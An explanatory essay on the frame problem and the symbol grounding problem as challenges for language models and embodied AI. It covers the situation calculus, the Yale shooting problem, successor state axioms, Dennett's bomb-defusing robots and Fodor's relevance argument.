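# The Frame Problem and the Symbol Grounding Problem as Obstacles to Language Models and Embodied AI

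## What the two problems are and what a language model is

The frame problem and the symbol grounding problem are long-standing problems in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind. The frame problem is how a reasoner can know what an action leaves unchanged and, more broadly, which of its beliefs are relevant to the matter at hand. The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols a machine handles can mean something to the machine itself, not only to the people who read them. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem in 1969. The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the grounding problem and gave it its standard statement in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). All three had in mind programs that reason with explicit sentences. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work differently, but *Evaluating Large Language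 Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) points out that their rapid progress has reopened both problems.

A kitchen errand shows both problems. Someone asks a robot to fetch a cup from the cupboard, and the cup has a teaspoon in it. When the robot carries the cup to the table, the spoon moves too, although nothing in the plan mentioned it. The teapot's position, the room's temperature and the date stay the same. The example is slightly adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, which imagines a robot that keeps a database of such facts and has to update it after every action. A simple robot could check every entry, but one that knew nearly as much as a person would face an enormous search every time it turned a motor. If it saved time by checking only what its plan mentioned, it would miss the fact that the spoon had moved.

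Now suppose the robot gets all of this right. It has an internal state, perhaps a string of letters or a pattern of numbers, that its engineers label "cup". Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to what it is about. The label doesn't supply that connection, because the program would run exactly as before if the engineers replaced "cup" with "G0047" throughout. The engineers can read the state as being about cups, but people can also read a shopping list, and the list understands nothing. The camera and gripper may supply the connection, but the same state may also become active in front of mugs, bowls and photographs of cups. We would then have to explain why it means *cup* and not *cup or bowl or photograph*.

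A machine could solve either problem without solving the other. A robot might keep perfect track of the spoon using symbols that mean nothing to it. Another might have a well-grounded word for cups but still fail to infer that moving a cup also moves its contents.

### Classical AI

Both problems grew out of classical AI, which builds a machine's knowledge from explicit, sentence-like representations and gives it rules for reasoning with them. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, described an early design, the "advice taker". Its memory would hold sentences in a formal language, such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), and general rules, such as "if x is at y, and y is at z, then x is at z". Given the further sentence want(at(I, airport)), the program would deduce, line by line, that it should walk to the car and drive, and would then act on that conclusion. It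 reasons by manipulating sentences, and its rules apply to a sentence because of its form, whatever the words in it stand for. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned the approach into a general hypothesis about minds, proposing that a physical system of this broad kind "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

Applying McCarthy's rule about "at" to the spoon gives a small example of the frame problem. From at(spoon, cup) and at(cup, table), the program can deduce that the spoon is at the table. But the rule holds only for a single moment. To use it after the robot has moved the cup, the program needs the fact that the spoon is still in the cup, which the rule doesn't guarantee. The program also has to drop the old sentence at(cup, cupboard), or it will deduce that the spoon is in two places.

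McCarthy also saw part of the wider problem. He warned that the program should never run its deductions over all its stored facts at once, because that would take too long. He located its intelligence, "if any", in the procedures that choose which premises to use, but he had only a sketch of those procedures. The published discussion of the paper includes an early hint of a problem with meaning. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that if "at" means something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", then McCarthy's rule is false, since a chain of neighbouring things would put everything next to everything else. The program would have had only the letters and the rule, without the knowledge of desks and airports that let the two men argue about what "at" means.

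### How a language model works and how it learns

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) arranged in layers. It learns from examples and has no such list of sentences. When someone types a request, the following happens.

A small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of *unbelievable*, which might become "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary of possible tokens before training starts and give each token a number, so at this stage "cup" is only an entry in a numbered list.

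The network then replaces each token number with a vector, a long list of numbers, learned in training, that serves as the token's starting description. The starting vector for "cup" is the same in a sentence about tea as in one about football trophies, apart from some information about the token's position.

Next, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says there can be dozens or even hundreds. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and another calculation then updates each vector separately. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) gives the example of the word "bank". If "river" appears nearby, attention can add that context to the vector for "bank", which distinguishes it from the bank that handles payments. By the last layer, the vectors represent tokens in their context.

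Finally, the network compares the last vector in the sequence with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score s, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v | context) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u))

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose only three tokens could follow "She put the cup back in the", and "cupboard" scored 3, "sink" 1 and "moon" 0. The formula gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The system picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

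The weights come from training, mainly from a phase called pretraining, in which developers run the network over an enormous body of text where the next token is always known. Whenever the network gives the actual next token a low probability, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Every position in a passage is a separate prediction, as *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) explains, so a page of text supplies hundreds of corrections. Pretraining for Olmo 3, a model whose developers published its training recipe, covered 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

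During this phase, nobody tells the network what a cup is, or that a spoon in a cup moves with it. The network can learn such things only to the extent that they help it predict text, which they might well do. For example, a story might have someone carry a cup with a spoon in it to the table and later reach for the spoon. A system that has kept track of the spoon can continue this story more easily. Researchers have to test trained models to find out whether training produces that kind of tracking or a simpler substitute that works most of the time.

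Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides this post-training by the source of the correction, which can be example answers, human preferences, or a program that checks the result. Example answers teach the model the form of a good reply. Human preferences teach it which replies people like. In the usual method, people rank several answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide changes to the language model's weights. A program can check the result by, for example, running a test on code or comparing a final number with the right one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on their own model, follows the same order.

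Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, but its effects can still be large. Olmo 3's post-training took 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of its pretraining. Türkoğlu describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early 2025 model whose developers used rules to reward correct answers and proper format, without first showing it example answers. During this training, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Unlike in text prediction, the model's output on checkable tasks succeeds or fails by a standard other than resemblance to what a person wrote.

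Saying that a language model "only predicts the next word" does not settle what the model can do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the inference behind this phrase the "redescription fallacy". The inference ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped animals for reproduction, but it does not follow that animals cannot see. Rejecting the inference removes a bad argument against language models, but does not show that they have any particular ability.

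The term "language model" has also become broader. A text-only model is trained without images, sound or robot data, while a multimodal model learns from text together with images, sound or video. Many arguments about grounding concern text-only models, because whatever such a model has learned about cups, it has learned from words. The leading products are no longer text-only. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts both text and images, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

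### Embodied AI

Embodied AI is the branch of AI that builds systems with a real or simulated body that sense their surroundings and act on them. Engineers use language models in these systems in two ways. They can put a general-purpose model in charge of a robot and have it write the plans or the code that moves the limbs. They can also train a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs commands for the robot's body directly. The general-purpose approach seemed weaker for some time, but Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 general language models held the top two places in the company's ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed for the job.

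Both problems are different for a system with a body. A robot that fails to account for the spoon may drop it on the floor, whereas the same failure in a chatbot produces only an error in a story. A robot's internal state for "cup" also has some connection to actual cups through its camera and hand, unlike that of a text-only model, but it remains open whether such a connection is enough for meaning.

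### What "obstacle" can mean

People who describe the frame problem or the grounding problem as an obstacle to AI may be making any of three claims. The first is that machines of a certain kind will fail at certain tasks. For example, the robot will lose track of the spoon, or bring a bowl instead of a cup. The second is that even if the robot did well in the kitchen, nobody could explain how it, or a person, finds the facts that matter. The third is that the machine would succeed without understanding anything, so it could fetch cups even though the word "cup" meant nothing to it.

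The philosopher John Searle separated these claims in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself in a closed room, following written rules for handling Chinese symbols that he could not read, and producing answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He denied that a computer running such a program would understand Chinese, and he denied that the program explained how people understand. His argument may be wrong, but no test score can refute it, because he assumed perfect performance from the start. Engineers who want only better and more useful programs, meanwhile, can ignore the philosophers' objections, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks of researchers in classical AI.

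Evidence about performance bears directly only on the claim that machines will fail. If a robot fetches a thousand cups without a mistake, anyone who predicted that it couldn't was wrong. Concluding that the robot understands what it is doing requires a further premise, such as that nothing without understanding could succeed so widely, and Searle rejected that premise. Explaining how the robot succeeds requires different evidence, mostly from looking inside the system. Test results can also mislead about failure itself. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can pass a test because the test items, or something close to them, were in its training data, and then fail when someone changes a detail. Such a hidden weakness still concerns the claim about failure, and new tests can expose it.

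As of late 2026, the evidence for that claim is mixed, and it is much stronger for software work than for physical tasks. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that its model of that name can run loosely specified engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and light industrial tasks, but across all the models tested, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Poor grip could explain many of the dishwasher failures, and we cannot tell from the success rate alone whether the grip was poor or the model lost track of what had moved.

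## The frame problem in logic

The logical frame problem is how to describe an action's effects in logic without writing out everything the action does not affect. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) ran into it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* while trying to prove that someone with a phone book and a telephone can get into conversation with a person who is at home.

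### The situation calculus and the telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes used a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write one out, so a program has only some facts about a situation. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to another, such as where a cup is. The formula at(cup, cupboard, s) means that the cup is in the cupboard in situation s, and result(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s.

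A designer can use these pieces to write rules about the effects of actions. Under one rule in the paper, if a person is at a safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from the person opening it with that key.

In the telephone plan, the caller looks up a person's number and then dials it. At the start, the caller has a phone book and a telephone, the other person is at home, and the book lists their number. Two general rules give the effects of these actions. Anyone who has the book and looks up a listed number then knows that number. Anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home is then in conversation with that person.

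The conclusion doesn't follow, though it seems to. The caller dials after looking up the number, so the dialling rule requires the caller to have a telephone, and the other person to be at home, in the situation after the lookup. The premises guarantee both only for the situation before it. They don't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish or sends the other person out of the house.

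McCarthy and Hayes got the proof to work by rewriting the lookup rule. In the new version, after looking up a number, the caller still has everything they had before, and the other person is still in the same place. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc", and the additions cover only one action. They pointed out that with n actions and m fluents, a designer might have to write down mn such conditions. A household robot with 100 actions and 200 fluents could need 20,000 of them, nearly all stating something like the fact that opening a drawer does not change the colour of the ceiling, and each new action could add another 200.

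Such a formula, which states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, is called a frame axiom. Some designers write separate axioms for a fluent that stays true and one that stays false. Counting this way, as Soutchanski (2025) does in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, doubles the worst case to 40,000 axioms.

The word "frame" comes from one of the remedies that McCarthy and Hayes sketched. A designer would attach fluents to a "frame" and describe each action by listing only the fluents it changes, with the rest presumed unchanged. Computer programs already work like this, since assigning a new value to one variable doesn't change the others.

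The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, has a smaller example that we can work through completely. An object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The designer has written two effect axioms:

- After someone paints x colour c, x has colour c.
- After someone moves x to position p, x is in position p.

From these we can deduce that A ends up in the garden, but not that it ends up blue. The painting did make it blue, but nothing rules out that the move changed its colour again. Two frame axioms close the gap:

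- If x has colour c before someone moves it, x has colour c afterwards.
- If x is in position p before someone paints it, x is in position p afterwards.

The deduction now succeeds. After the painting, A is blue (effect axiom) and still in the house (frame axiom). After the move, A is in the garden (effect axiom) and still blue (frame axiom). Two actions and two fluents make four pairs, but only two needed a frame axiom, because each action changes one of the fluents. In a realistic domain, most actions leave most fluents unchanged, so the number of frame axioms is much closer to mn.

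### Why classical logic cannot state the rule of thumb

People seem to rely on a single rule of thumb, that things stay the same unless there is reason to think they have changed. They presumably don't store 20,000 separate facts about drawers and ceilings. Researchers call this rule the common sense law of inertia, and a designer would like to write it down once in place of all those facts.

Classical logic cannot express such a rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose we learn that the move dropped A into a pot of red paint. We want to withdraw the conclusion that A is still blue, but the frame axiom about moving still yields "blue" and the new information yields "red", so we get a contradiction. We could write the exception into the axiom, so that moving x preserves its colour unless x lands in paint. But then the program could not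 conclude that A was still blue until it had proved that A had not landed in paint, and there would always be another exception to add.

So researchers turned to non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that a property applies to as few things as the known facts allow. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) states that the resulting conclusions are conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones.

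In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986), McCarthy applied the method to the frame problem by way of "abnormality". One general axiom takes the place of all the frame axioms:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬abnormal(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". In words, if fluent f holds in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to action a in s, then f still holds after a. The designer adds the known exceptions, such as that an object's old colour is abnormal with respect to painting the object a new colour.

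The axiom is useless by itself, because we would still have to prove thousands of statements that something is not abnormal. Circumscription supplies them all at once. A model is any complete way things could go that fits the axioms. It is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. The program may conclude whatever is true in every minimal model. In some models of the painting story, moving A also changes its colour, but these are not minimal because they contain an abnormality that the story does not require. A is blue at the end of every minimal model. If we add the pot of red paint to the story, that abnormality becomes unavoidable, and the program correctly stops concluding that A ends up blue.

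### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy hoped that minimising abnormality would give the right answers in general. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a very short story and found that it failed. Both worked at Yale, so the story became known as the Yale shooting problem.

A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots the person. Hanks and McDermott used four axioms, which amount to the following:

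1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shooting.
4. Whatever holds, and is not abnormal with respect to an event, still holds after the event.

No axiom connects waiting with any change at all. Everybody expects the person to die.

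We can reach that outcome by going through the events in order and assuming as little abnormality as possible at each one. Loading the gun gives no reason to think the person dies, so the person is alive and the gun is loaded. Waiting gives no reason to think anything changes, so the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 then requires that the shot kill the person, which is an abnormality.

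But we can also start from the end and assume that nothing abnormal happens at the shot, so the person survives. By axiom 3, the gun cannot have been loaded at the time of the shot. By axiom 2, it was loaded just after the loading, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is abnormal. This story also fits all four axioms.

| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
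| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead, gun still loaded | alive |
| The one abnormality | "alive" at the shooting | "loaded" at the waiting |

(The gun is still loaded after the shot in the intended model because no axiom mentions that firing empties it.)

Some abnormality has to occur, because if the gun stays loaded through the wait, the shot kills the person, which is itself an abnormality. Each of the two models contains exactly one abnormality, and the two abnormalities are different, so both models are minimal. Hanks and McDermott found that there are no other minimal models. The program may conclude only what is true in both models, so it cannot conclude whether the person is alive or dead at the end of the story.

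People prefer the intended model because they follow events forward in time, and nothing in the story explains why the gun would become unloaded during the wait. Hanks and McDermott used Yoav Shoham's term "chronologically minimal" for the preferred kind of model, in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Circumscription as it then stood could not express this preference, because it compares sets of abnormalities without regard to when they happen. The same problem arose when they rewrote the story in two other non-monotonic logics.

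Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz were each working on a repair that did take time into account, but this did little to reassure Hanks and McDermott. Putting abnormalities as late as possible is right for this story, but they remarked that if several years passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. More importantly, they thought the repairs gave up the method's original attraction, which was that one simple, general principle would deliver common sense. If a designer has to work out the right conclusions first and then find a version of circumscription that yields them, the logic contributes little. They wrote that the circumscription axioms usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

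That criticism seems right about circumscription as a general theory of common sense, but it does not rule out a solution to the frame problem. The best-known solution came from pursuing a narrower goal.

### Successor state axioms

In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter, building on work by Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert, published what he called "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the paper's title. It uses only classical logic. For each fluent, the designer specifies what could change it, instead of listing what each action leaves unchanged.

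Soutchanski derives the axiom for colour, and it takes three steps. The designer starts with the effect axiom and rewrites it so that it covers any action a: if a is painting x colour c, then x has colour c afterwards. Next comes an assumption of completeness, that nothing except painting changes an object's colour. As a formula, this means that if x had colour c before a and does not have it afterwards, then a was painting x some other colour. Combining the two gives the successor state axiom:

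colour(x, result(a, s)) = c ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ [∀d (a = paint(x, d) → d = c) ∧ colour(x, s) = c]

Here ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", and ∀d means "for every colour d". In words, x has colour c after an action if and only if the action was painting x colour c, or x already had colour c and the action was not painting x a different colour.

Suppose someone paints an object blue and then moves it. After paint(A, Blue), the part before the "or" makes A blue. The next action, move(A, Garden), is not a painting action, so the part after the "or" applies and A is still blue. This needs no separate axiom about moving and colour, because the axiom holds for every action a, including opening a door, using the telephone and electing a prime minister. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, point out that the completeness assumption amounts to a set of frame axioms. If only painting changes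 colours, then every other action leaves them unchanged.

For a fluent that is simply true or false, the general pattern is that it holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. Applied to the gun, with the more realistic assumption that firing empties it, the pattern gives:

loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ [loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot]

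The victim needs an axiom too:

alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬[a = shoot ∧ loaded(s)]

After loading, the gun is loaded and the person is alive. Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so it changes neither fact. The axiom for "loaded" allows only shooting to unload the gun, so the mysterious unloading cannot happen during the wait. When someone then shoots, the gun is still loaded and the person dies.

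Soutchanski counts F + A axioms for F fluents and A actions: one successor state axiom for each fluent and one axiom for each action describing when it is possible. For the household robot, that makes 300 axioms, down from 40,000 counted the same way. The total leaves out the axioms stating that differently named actions are different (that waiting is not shooting, for example). Their number grows with the square of the number of actions, but they all follow one pattern, so a program can generate them. Brachman and Levesque note that each successor state axiom is also usually short, since its length is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, and few actions typically do.

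Reiter's title includes the word "sometimes" because his solution depends on several assumptions. The designer must list every way each fluent can change. Actions must happen one at a time, take no time, and have definite outcomes, which excludes tossing a coin. The designer must also work out all the indirect effects in advance and write them in as if they were direct.

Non-monotonic reasoning is also still needed, but the designer now has to do it instead of the program. Suppose we learn that the gun has a catch that ejects the bullet. In Reiter's system we cannot just add this fact, because it contradicts the axiom that only shooting unloads the gun. The designer has to replace that axiom.

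Reasoning with short axioms can still be slow. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) separates the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from an inferential one. To find the complete state of the household after ten actions, a program that applies the axioms step by step has to work out all 200 fluents ten times, although nearly all of them stay the same throughout.

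Planning programs had long used a practical way around this. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, keeps a list of the facts that currently hold. Each action has preconditions and effects, and carrying it out deletes some facts from the list and adds others. *Natural Events* (Bell, 2007) gives the example of a robot hand lifting block x off block y. The preconditions are that x is on y, that nothing is on x, and that the hand is empty. Afterwards the planner deletes these three facts and adds that the hand is holding x and that nothing is on y. By convention, everything else on the list stays the same. The program needs no frame axioms and spends no time on facts that don't change, but it depends completely on the designer having listed every effect.

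### Indirect effects

Listing every effect of an action is hard because some effects are indirect and depend on the circumstances. Representing these indirect effects is called the ramification problem. In Bell's example, a robot moves while holding a block, so the block moves too. Similarly, when the cup is moved with the spoon in it, a STRIPS planner that updates only the cup's location will still list the spoon as being in the cupboard.

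The law of inertia does not solve the problem and can even make it worse. Before the robot moves the cup out of the cupboard, the spoon is in both the cup and the cupboard. Afterwards, it cannot be in both. Either it has left the cupboard with the cup, or it has stayed on the shelf and is no longer in the cup. Each outcome involves one change to the spoon, so minimising change alone gives no reason to prefer the ordinary outcome, in which the spoon moves with the cup.

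Successor state axioms let the designer write in indirect effects by hand, for example by stating that an object changes place if someone carries it or carries something it is in. This works for a simple case like a spoon in a container, but it becomes very laborious for a device with hundreds of connected parts, where flipping one switch can have different consequences depending on the state of all the others.

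*The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (Lifschitz, 2015) describes a program that faced this problem. The RCS Advisor checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space if several parts of its control system had failed. For a switch, its designers wrote down only the immediate effect, that the switch changes position, and general rules about the circuitry produced the rest. For everything else they relied on the frame default, which Reiter had published in 1980, well before the successor state axioms. Under this default, if a fact holds before an action and we can consistently assume that it still holds afterwards, we may conclude that it does. In the RCS Advisor, a wire keeps its value from one moment to the next unless the program can derive that it doesn't.

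According to Lifschitz, the frame default looked like a failure in 1987. Nobody had tried it on a specific problem, no software existed for reasoning with it, and the Yale shooting problem had made the approach suspect. That suspicion was not quite fair, because Hanks and McDermott had translated McCarthy's abnormality method into Reiter's logic rather than using the frame default itself. In the same year, researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already contained something very similar to the default. Prolog treats "not p" as established when its attempt to prove p fails. Researchers later developed this connection further in programs called answer set solvers. Lifschitz gives one of these solvers a simple story in which Alice is in a room, Bob is not, and Bob enters. The solver derives that both are now in the room, without needing an axiom that Alice stays where she is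 when Bob arrives.

This style of programming also avoids the unintended ending of the Yale story, because its rules work in only one direction. The program derives a death from a loaded gun and a shot. It has no rule for inferring from the person's survival that the gun was unloaded, so nothing blocks the default assumption that the gun stays loaded.

### Endless preconditions

The qualification problem concerns whether an action will work at all. McCarthy and Hayes noticed it in the same telephone example. Even when the caller still has the telephone, the plan can fail in many ways, and they listed seven:

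- Someone has torn out the page with the number.
- The caller is blind.
- Someone has deliberately inked out the number.
- The telephone company printed the wrong entry.
- The other person got a telephone only recently.
- The phone system is out of order.
- The other person is suddenly incapacitated.

A designer could add a condition to the rules to exclude each of these, but people can always think of more. McCarthy later made the same point with the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. In Bell's retelling, the boat must have oars and must not leak, hit a rock, or be overturned by a hippopotamus.

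A longer list of conditions would not help much, even if someone could finish it. Bell cites an example that Bertrand Russell gave in 1913. A man puts a penny in a ticket machine, and an earthquake upsets the machine before the ticket comes out. We could make the rule that a penny produces a ticket safe by including the whole environment in its conditions, but those conditions would almost never recur, so the rule would be useless for prediction. Similarly, a program that had to verify every condition before acting would never get as far as dialling.

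McCarthy and Hayes suggested a rule that uses the word "normally". If the other person is at home, dialling their number normally leads to a conversation, and the program may conclude that it probably will unless it has information to the contrary, such as that the phone system is broken. They warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless", but the proposal is recognisably an early form of non-monotonic reasoning.

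Reiter's approach, as Soutchanski presents it, ignores minor qualifications and assumes that the designer has stated all the preconditions that matter. For a robot to pick up an object, Brachman and Levesque require that its hand be empty, that the object not be too heavy, and that the robot be next to it. Ignoring minor qualifications is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but somebody still has to decide which ones are minor, and the logic does not help with that decision.

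### How far the logical problem is solved

Shanahan writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the frame problem, in its technical form, is "more-or-less solved". A full solution has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects as well as the simple cases, and he judges several existing solutions adequate for logic-based AI research. Lifschitz reaches a similar judgement about the frame default, which by 2001 was supported by efficient software and had an important application. The evidence supports both judgements. The number of axioms no longer grows unmanageably, the methods give the right answer for the Yale story, and a program has used them on a real spacecraft's equipment.

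The logical frame problem is therefore a poor reason to think that machines cannot keep track of change. It was also specific to machines that reason with logical axioms. Shanahan says it does not come up in the daily work of researchers who build robots without sentence-like representations, and nobody writes frame axioms for a language model either. These systems can still make mistakes about the spoon, but not because they lack axioms.

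All of these solutions require a person to first choose the fluents and actions and decide which effects and preconditions to write down. Engineers could do this for the Shuttle's control system because they had designed it and knew its parts. Nobody has drawn up such a list for an ordinary kitchen, and the fact that matters may be one that no one thought to include. Better axioms do not solve the wider problem that philosophers took from the frame problem, which is how a reasoner finds the relevant facts without examining everything it knows.

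## The frame problem as a problem of relevance

Philosophers took up this wider problem of relevance in the late 1970s and 1980s, borrowing the name "frame problem" from logicians. Its best-known statement is Daniel Dennett's story about three robots in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984).

### Dennett's three robots

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but it didn't infer that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along. It can work out whether an action will have its intended effect, but it doesn't work out the side effects.

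The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb goes off. R1D1's deductions are correct, but it has no way of telling which ones are worth making.

The designers then teach their next model, R2D1, to sort implications into relevant and irrelevant ones and ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. It can tell which implications are relevant, but it has no way to leave most of its knowledge unexamined, so it must derive every implication, as R1D1 did, and then classify each one as well.

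Adding axioms would not help R2D1, because in classical logic a new axiom never removes a conclusion. Dennett cites the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that a system with added axioms about relevance could still derive all the useless theorems, along with new ones about how useless they are. Non-monotonic logics let a program withdraw conclusions, but Dennett thought they might at best be part of a solution.

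### Finding knowledge in time

Dennett thought that people face the same problem and overlook it because they cope so easily. He describes making himself a turkey sandwich and pouring a beer as a midnight snack. He has to know that friction will keep the turkey between the slices of bread while he carries the plate, and that beer poured into the glass is no longer in the bottle. He also knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest. He surely doesn't run through all of this as he makes the snack. But if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned, he would have drawn on what he knows about poison and acted differently, so he isn't following a blind routine either.

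Knowledge also has to become available quickly. Dennett would not call a creature intelligent if it could solve any problem but needed a million years to do it. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs", he writes, unless its design lets it find the right knowledge at the right time.

Dennett argues that a robot with perfect expectations about the future would still face the frame problem. He is answering some philosophers who thought it was only the old problem of induction, the problem of how past experience justifies such expectations. Suppose R1D1 knows that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before the bomb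 explodes.

McCarthy replied in a short note, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He objected that an encyclopedia could not even walk, because it contains only knowledge and a robot also needs a mechanism to use it. He was right that Dennett had proposed no such mechanism, as Dennett himself had acknowledged. McCarthy also wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem in logic and find another name for the wider one. He liked "prediction problem", a term he credited to the AI researcher Drew McDermott. Hayes said more bluntly that the philosopher Jerry Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", a remark quoted by Sperber and Wilson in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996).

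The complaint is fair, and Dennett had apologised in advance for borrowing the name. Using it for both problems makes it look as if the logicians had failed, when they had largely solved the problem they set themselves. But renaming the wider problem would not make it any easier.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor thought the relevance problem showed that much of human thinking could not be computation, at least as anyone then understood computation. His argument, which he developed in several works from *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) onwards, runs roughly as follows:

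1. Any belief can bear on any other, given suitable background beliefs, so nobody can fix in advance which beliefs are relevant to a question.
2. A computation responds only to local properties of the representations it handles, that is, to their form.
3. Relevance is not a local property. It depends on how a belief relates to other beliefs, and in the extreme case to all of them.
4. Computing what is relevant would therefore mean examining far too many beliefs, yet people do it quickly and reasonably well.
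5. So the thinking by which people form beliefs and make decisions is not computation of this kind.

Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives an everyday example of the first step. The result of tonight's football match can be relevant to whether there is beer in your friend's fridge, even though the two seem unrelated. It is relevant if your friend's favourite team was playing and your friend drinks too much whenever it wins.

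Fodor exempted perception from the argument. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to people who have measured them. The visual system evidently can't use the belief that they are equal. A process that can use only limited information has little to search, so Fodor thought science could explain it. He was pessimistic about everything else, and proposed a "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science", according to which the more information a mental process can draw on, the less anybody understands it.

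The first step is hard to deny, but it shows only that any belief *could* be relevant. Fodor's conclusion needs the stronger claim that people somehow take account of every belief that is relevant. Sperber and Wilson reply that nobody does. In their example, you choose to cook osso bucco for your grandmother because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You forget that she once said it was impossible to find good veal any more. Your choice is still reasonable, although you failed to use relevant evidence you had.

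Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, go further and argue that no physical system could meet Fodor's standard of rationality, so psychologists should drop it. In *So how does the mind work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that Fodor arrived at this standard by modelling everyday thinking on science, in which a fact from botany may turn out to matter to astronomy. But a whole community makes such connections over a very long time, and common sense manages nothing comparable. These replies seem correct, and they make the fourth step much less mysterious, but they don't explain why people find the relevant facts as often as they do.

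The second and third steps are also weaker than they look. Although the form of the sentence "the home team won" does not show whether it is relevant to beer, a program can respond to local cues that usually accompany relevance. Chow points out that a few such cues might be enough to identify the kind of situation one is in. The program would sometimes make mistakes, as people do.

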